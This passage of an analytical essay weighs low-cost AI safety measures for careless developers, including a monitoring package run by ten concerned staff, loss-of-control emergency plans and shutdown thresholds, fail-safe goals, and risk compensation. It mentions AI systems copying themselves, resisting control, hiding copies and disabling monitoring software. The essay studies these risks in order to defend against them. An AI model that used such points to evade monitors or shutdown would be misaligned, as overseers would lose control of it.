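The monitoring package removes 20 units of harm only if a company that cares little about safety runs it. The funder therefore has to ask what could work at such a company, and whether the same measures really have such small downsides in better futures.

### What a measure needs to work under neglect

A measure must need little money or computing power, because a neglectful developer won't give it much of either. It must also not slow down other people's work, because hurried engineers will remove anything that does. A few employees or outsiders must be able to use it without the leaders' support, because the leaders won't promote it. It must be ready well before it is needed, because the company won't do the research itself.

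A measure that usually meets each of these requirements can still fail often. Suppose the package is ready in time in 80% of worst futures, someone installs it in 80% of those, and the company keeps it in 80% of the futures where it is installed. It is then in use in 51% of worst futures. To remove 20 units of harm on average across all worst futures, it would have to remove 39 in those where it is in use.

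The measure should also work when a company applies it half-heartedly. Redwood Research notes in *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* that a company under pressure from regulators or its own staff will do what satisfies them, which may not be what reduces the risk most. Such a company has little reason to make a safety measure work well. Redwood therefore favours techniques that outsiders can check, and considers it easier to check whether a company could contain a misaligned model than whether its model is misaligned.

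Measures that need a new law are a poor bet if governments also neglect AI risk. For *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) questioned 24 American experts in early 2025 and found limited optimism about comprehensive federal action. That was before the incidents of 2026, but the White House accord that followed them is still voluntary.

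### Ten people inside the company

Shlegeris imagines a company that sometimes talks about AI risk but doesn't take misalignment seriously, though ten of its employees do. These employees can start projects without asking permission, as people often can at start-ups, but they have so little influence that they must avoid causing so much trouble that the company would rather fire them.

He sometimes imagines them with 3% of the company's computing power. Anything they do that affects another team's work has to be very simple, though their own tools can be as complicated as they like. They could collect evidence of danger to persuade their colleagues, make it harder for AI systems to escape, or try to build a model that people could trust with further safety work.

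Several readers doubted that the ten would achieve much. One, drawing on experience at Google, said there are "approximately zero useful things" that make nobody's work harder. Another agreed, saying that engineers who have just got something working want to move on, and that any change might break it. Someone replied that Google's systems are more complicated than most.

The first critic allowed one likely exception, reviewing what AI systems had already done inside the company. This delays hardly anyone, and the company might welcome it if the review also produced analyses it wanted. The drawback for the funder is that a review the next morning might come too late to stop a system from copying itself.

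Readers also disputed the 3%. If the company has about 1,000 researchers, ten people are 1% of them. One reader argued for a higher figure because some safety work, such as monitoring how staff use the models, is easy to justify on other grounds. The critic from Google put it nearer 0.3%, because safety teams need less computing power than the teams that build models and this company values their work less. But he thought a team could do useful work even with 0.3%, so the package probably doesn't depend on which figure is right.

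Access to information may matter more. The company might keep its teams separate, in which case the ten would need help from every team that did something risky. Even if it didn't, information spreads poorly in an organisation of more than a thousand people. The company might also decide that people who worry about misalignment cause trouble and stop hiring them. Or it might automate so much that a handful of trusted people could run its most important project in secret. The package would then be useless, because the people who wanted to install it wouldn't know where to do so.

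How much the ten could accomplish depends on who they are. Both sides in the discussion thought that at least some of them would need unusual drive and political skill, and ten safety researchers picked at random might achieve little. Shlegeris usually advises people not to leave a company with very few safety staff, though his advice depends on their skills. Others replied that those who left had often concluded they could do better work elsewhere.

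In the later essay for Redwood Research, he says he is "less into this theory of change" and more interested in persuading companies to accept larger costs for safety. He worries that he has thought too much about how to use weak influence and too little about how to get major changes. But he still thinks a few people using cheap techniques are reasonably likely to be an important source of protection.

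A reader of the later essay pointed out that monitoring software can itself have security holes, and that AI systems are getting better at hacking. A crude package that can contain this year's models might therefore be easy for later ones to disable.

Low-budget techniques are also useful in better futures, because they let a rushed but reasonable developer get more safety from the little time and money it has. Careful developers would build something better than the package only if they had time to do it, a condition missing from the funder's assumption that they would.

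### Research for someone else to use

Shlegeris expects that, when the danger comes, far more people who worry about catastrophe will work outside the neglectful company than inside it. Those outside could help the ten inside by doing research that the company can use with little effort. What they should do depends on whether one irresponsible company is ahead of everyone else or several companies, some irresponsible, are level.

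If an irresponsible company is clearly ahead, its systems are the most dangerous. Shlegeris suggests that responsible companies further behind should perhaps prioritize research the leader can adopt over reducing the risks from their own systems. This is a lot to ask, since the benefit goes to an irresponsible competitor.

If several companies are equally advanced, the careful ones can do the research that everyone needs. Concerned staff at an irresponsible company should then concentrate on preventing a disaster there. Suppose, for illustration, that each of three careful companies has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, a careless one has a 40% chance, and these risks are independent. The chance of at least one disaster is 56%. Halving the risk at the careless company lowers this to 42%, while halving it at all three careful companies lowers it only to 49%.

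One reader of the essay pointed out that an irresponsible developer might stop its staff from looking for evidence of danger or publishing it, but might also distrust evidence from outside the company. He didn't know how to weigh the two problems.

Most research of this kind helps in better futures too, because careful companies can read the same papers. Only the last step, turning a result into something a small team can install in an afternoon, is specific to neglect. If that step doesn't take long, a funder could pay for the research now as a broad measure and leave the last step until a neglectful leader seems likely.

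### Preparing for a loss of control

Governments can prepare for a *loss of control*, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Government plans avoid the weakest point of the package because they don't require a company to install anything. The idea comes from fields such as counter-terrorism and pandemic preparedness. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) explains that experts in these fields prepare for threats without knowing their exact nature or timing.

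The main difficulty is knowing when to act. In the RAND study *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Detection relied mainly on developers' own tests and monitoring, which is a poor basis for a plan that has to work when a developer is neglectful. Somani and colleagues also warn that containment may fail if AI systems gain control of significant resources before anyone notices. They recommend protected channels for employees to report problems, regular emergency exercises, and research on how to contain a system quickly. They also want governments to consider requiring companies to report incidents.

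Others have since worked on parts of the problem. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, distinguish degrees of loss of control and offer policymakers tools they can use now. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* defines five warning levels, starting with normal operation. At the second level, signs appear only in research or controlled tests, and at the third there may be isolated incidents in real use. The break-in at Hugging Face would be hard to place on this scale because it began in a test and ended on another company's servers.

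*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that Chinese authorities group AI security incidents with natural disasters. A Chinese national standards committee issued an emergency guide for generative AI services in September 2025. In the United States, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues ran an exercise called "Robot Insurgency" four times, as described in *Infinite Potential* (2025). The players acted as a committee of the National Security Council and had to recommend a response.

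Gruetzemacher (2026) offers the fullest plan, in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*. He separates accidents, such as many AI systems interacting too fast for people to follow, from cases where a system deliberately resists control. For accidents, he recommends *circuit breakers*, which act automatically and are easy to reset. Stock exchanges already halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down when they exceed safe limits. He thinks these precedents would let governments and companies introduce circuit breakers for AI now with fairly little political difficulty.

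A system that resists control needs a different response, because it will adapt to whatever people do. Officials would begin by isolating it, then disrupt networks and data centres if that failed, and cut off power only as a last resort. They would keep each step in force until they had verified that it worked. They would also have to remove the threat before restoring services, since a contained system might start up again from a hidden copy.

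Gruetzemacher expects that an emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure would endanger billions of people by interrupting food, water and medical care. He therefore suggests that officials take such a step only when an incident threatens about as much damage as the shutdown would cause.

Stored food and backup power make a shutdown less harmful, so officials can order one sooner. Suppose, with invented figures, that an incident would do 100 units of harm if it got out of hand, and that a shutdown would certainly prevent this but do 60 units of harm itself. Officials should order the shutdown only if they think the incident is more than 60% likely to get out of hand. If better preparation reduced the harm from the shutdown to 20 units, they could order it once the likelihood passed 20%. Gruetzemacher adds that a credible threat of shutdown might deter an AI system from trying to take over,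 though nobody knows whether such a system would weigh the risks as he expects.

Circuit breakers can also go off by mistake. Suppose an automatic shutdown, like the package, removed 20 units of harm in the worst future and added 2 in the better one. If it also had a 10% chance of a false alarm in the better future that added another 30 units, the average harm it added there would rise from 2 units to 5. Its break-even probability against doing nothing would rise from 9.1% to 20%, which would eliminate the funder's expected gain.

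Much emergency preparation would be useful even if humans never lost control of AI. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that damaging AI incidents may become a persistent feature of life as agents spread through the economy. Food reserves would help after other disasters, and Gruetzemacher expects that controls on equipment for engineering dangerous organisms would also hinder terrorists. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* argues that defences able to stop a hostile superintelligence could also stop an obedient one in the hands of a criminal, a rogue state or a company trying to seize power, though it is very uncertain whether such defences are possible.

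Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, explains that there is so little preparation, despite its wide usefulness, because a few organisations bear the costs while the benefits are spread over everyone. He proposes a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would state in advance what they would do in given emergencies. Companies might post a bond and lose it if they didn't act as promised, which would make it more expensive for a neglectful company to file a plan it didn't intend to follow.

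Preparation also appeals to people who don't want to slow AI down. CNAS (2025), an American security think tank, includes incident response among the ways the federal government could manage AI risks without overregulating. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) calls for the United States to prioritise avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, and presents this as an alternative to racing or restricting progress. This broad support makes emergency preparation easier for a funder to promote than a measure for one kind of company. It may also lead governments to eventually pay for preparation without the funder's help.

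### Making failure less terrible

Emergency plans are meant to restore control. In *Suffering-focused AI safety*, Gloor (2016) considers what people could do about cases where such plans fail. He calls a measure "fail-safe" if it would lead an uncontrolled AI to cause less suffering than it otherwise would. He writes from the view that preventing suffering matters most. On this view, some outcomes would be worse than human extinction, because an AI that spread through space might create vast numbers of suffering minds, for example in simulations it ran to learn something.

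Gloor argues that avoiding the worst outcomes may be much easier than achieving an excellent one, which would require people to get everything right. A single figure for the worst future doesn't separate its worst outcomes from its less severe ones. Suppose the −100 in the funder's table is an average of a 1% chance of −1,000 and a 99% chance of about −91. A measure that turned the −1,000 into another −91 would raise that average by about 9 units without changing the probability of a disaster.

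One of Gloor's proposals is a *backup goal*, a simpler and less ambitious goal that would take over if an AI's main goal turned out to violate certain safety criteria. He admits that it would be hard to agree on the criteria and to make sure the backup took over at the right time. In a better future, a backup that took over by mistake might spoil a good outcome.

He also sees that such measures are hardest to introduce in careless projects, because someone has to persuade the developers to care. He proposes a *dummy goal* that is easy to program and interesting enough for researchers to use in their experiments for their own reasons. If one of the experiments unexpectedly produced a very powerful AI, its goal would at least be fairly harmless. This suits a neglectful company well, since nobody there has to care about safety. But he assumes that developers write an AI's goal into its program.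 Today's developers shape a model's aims by training, so a dummy goal would be much harder to install.

Fail-safe measures can also conflict with ordinary safety work. Gloor worries about *near misses*, in which an AI cares about beings like humans but misunderstands what is good for them, and creates enormous numbers of them in misery. An AI with no interest in such beings might cause less suffering. Suppose extinction counts as −100 and a near miss as −1,000, and that safety research makes extinction 10 percentage points less likely, with 8 of those points going to success and 2 to near misses. The research then prevents 10 units of expected harm but adds 20. Someone who considers a near miss only as bad as extinction would see a gain of 8 units, so the disagreement is mostly about values. Gloor proposes solving the problems behind the worst near misses first.

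A year later, Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, stressed how much the two kinds of work overlap. Some research on making AI safe also helps to prevent vast suffering, although some safeguards may help specifically against it. They also argue that people with many different values want to prevent such suffering. More recently, a reader of Shlegeris's essay suggested fail-safe measures for the ten employees in case everything else proved too ambitious. But the reader wasn't sure this was realistic, and the funder can't pay for such measures until there is a specific design.

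### When safer technology invites less care

A safety measure can lead people to take more risks, which economists call *risk compensation*. Seat belts may encourage some drivers to go faster, though usually not by enough to cancel the benefit. Robert Trager and four co-authors modelled how this could happen in AI, and *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) lets readers try the model.

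Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a model in which a developer can accept more risk in return for a more capable system. A safety breakthrough makes a system of any given capability less dangerous, but the announcement explains that companies may respond by building more capable systems to beat their rivals, until the risk is as high as it was before the breakthrough.

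A simpler model without rivals illustrates the mechanism. Suppose a developer chooses a level of performance *x*, between 0 and a technical limit of 1. The chance of disaster is *cx*, where *c* is how dangerous the technology is. The developer maximises

*x*(1 − *cx*)^*k*

where *k* is how much weight it gives to safety. Setting the derivative to zero gives *cx* = 1/(*k* + 1). The chance of disaster therefore depends only on how much the developer cares, and not on how dangerous the technology is, unless the developer reaches the technical limit first. The table compares a careless developer, with *k* = 1, and a careful one, with *k* = 9.

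| Danger of the technology (*c*) | Careless: performance | Careless: chance of disaster | Careful: performance | Careful: chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.1 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 50% | 0.2 | 10% |
| 0.25 | 1 | 25% | 0.4 | 10% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 10% | 1 | 10% |
| 0.05 | 1 | 5% | 1 | 5% |

When *c* falls from 1 to 0.5, neither developer becomes safer, because both use the improvement to increase performance. The careless developer is then at the technical limit, so when *c* falls to 0.25, its chance of disaster halves. The careful developer again uses the improvement to increase performance, which benefits its customers but doesn't make the world safer.

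Modeling Cooperation reaches the same conclusion from the full model. Safety improvements may be most useful when companies are not safety-conscious, because such companies already push performance as far as they can. This supports measures aimed at neglect, but it also gives a reason to doubt that a small improvement does much good among moderately careful companies. The reasoning assumes that the technical limit on performance stays fixed. If researchers keep raising it, careless companies will also compensate for safety improvements by pushing performance further. A safety improvement could even raise the total risk in the full model, but only under assumptions that Modeling Cooperation considers very unlikely in practice.

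In the worst future, managers could give their AI systems more freedom because software was watching those systems. The package might then remove only 10 units of harm on balance, and the funder would need a credence of about 17% in that future, up from 9.1%, to prefer the package to doing nothing.

The crude package could also make the worst future more likely. A hurried company that would have built good monitoring might install the package instead and turn to other things. Each percentage point added to the chance of the worst future reduces the package's advantage over doing nothing by 0.78 units. At 20%, that advantage is 2.4 units, so it disappears if the package raises the chance to 23.1%. If the problem has a 40% chance of being hard, as before, the share of hard futures with a neglectful leader would have to rise from 50% to about 58%, which means the package would have to make about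 15% of the careful leaders in those futures neglectful.

One crude piece of software seems unlikely to have that large an effect. A whole programme of cheap measures could more plausibly have it, especially if companies or politicians took the programme as proof that they had dealt with the problem. Redwood Research warns that pressure for safety can be diverted into measures that are only for show. A funder who already prefers the package to the broad measure has less room for error. At a credence of 30%, the package leads by 1.6 units, and a rise to about 32.1% would cancel that lead.

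Funders could avoid the neglectful company and help its careful rivals win. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) model developers that divide their spending between safety and performance, and calculate how cheaper computing power would change their choices. They find that subsidies for safety-conscious developers do not reliably promote safety unless those developers are much more safety-conscious than their rivals. The funder would therefore need to know which companies are more careful and by how much, and the evidence from grades and promises is too weak for that.

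### Restrictions for a problem that may be soluble

Halting or severely restricting AI development is the remedy if the safety problem is insoluble, but it may do harm if the problem is soluble. Suppose a restriction gains 30 units of value if the problem is insoluble and loses 5 if it is soluble, because useful technology arrives later. The restriction is then worth imposing if the chance that the problem is insoluble is above 14%. If the restriction also slows careful companies and lets a careless one overtake them, the loss might be 15 units, which would raise the threshold to 33%.

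Whether a restriction has this effect depends largely on who obeys it. If the computing power used for AI grows fourfold each year, a company with a sixteenth of the leaders' resources can reach their present level in two years. A restriction that doesn't cover such a company may therefore gain only two years. Researchers could use that time to solve the problem, but if the problem is insoluble, the restriction only postpones the disaster.

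Less careful companies, however, may find it harder to attract good staff and customers once standards exist, and may then adopt standards of their own. Even rules that companies can evade may change their behaviour, because evasion risks bad publicity and discontent among employees. Building an off switch without yet using it, as Barnett and Scher propose, would also limit the damage.

A funder who thinks AI will probably be easy to make safe may also object to much milder measures. If market pressure alone makes companies careful enough, safety spending takes money from other problems, and delaying AI may prolong dangers that AI would have helped reduce. The monitoring package does little of this harm because it delays nothing and takes only a small team away from other work.

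### Benefits the table leaves out

The table values the package at −2 in the better future, on the assumption that nobody there benefits from it. But the engineers who write it would learn to monitor AI systems, and careful companies might hire them. Researchers might learn from the package's failures, and hurried but careful developers might use parts of it. At a credence of 20%, these side benefits need to be worth only 0.75 units in the better future for the package to match the broad measure.

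The package might also produce evidence that makes neglect less likely. If it caught a system trying to copy itself, the ten employees could show their managers the evidence. At a credence of 20%, the package would match the broad measure if it lowered the chance of the worst future by only about 0.8 percentage points. The effect is risk compensation in reverse, and it is just as hard to estimate. The evidence might come too late to change the future, or it might stay inside the company.

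Some AI safety planners look for measures that would help a little if partly successful and a great deal if completely successful, even when other safety efforts go badly. A cheap alignment technique that kept working on much more capable systems would be an example. It could prevent a catastrophe even if governments set no standards and no careful company were in the lead, because careless companies could afford to use it. Better protection against the theft of AI models is a more doubtful case. It could help a great deal, but even excellent security would not make the models behave well.

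The cheap alignment technique helps *even if* other efforts fail, while the package helps *only if* they fail. To work under neglect, a measure must have a low cost and place little burden on other people. Those traits make it attractive to any developer, so a funder preparing for neglect doesn't have to choose measures that help only if other efforts fail.

The funder could therefore ask the team to make the package useful to hurried but careful developers as well. Suppose this lowered the outcome by 0.5 units in every future and raised it by 3 units in half of the better ones. The package would then be worth −80.5 in the worst future and −1 in the better one. At a credence of 20%, its expected outcome would be −16.9, slightly above the broad measure's −17. But each added feature can fail or slow engineers down. If the new version were even a little less likely to stay in use at a neglectful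 company, the funder would lose more in the worst future than the change gained in the better one.
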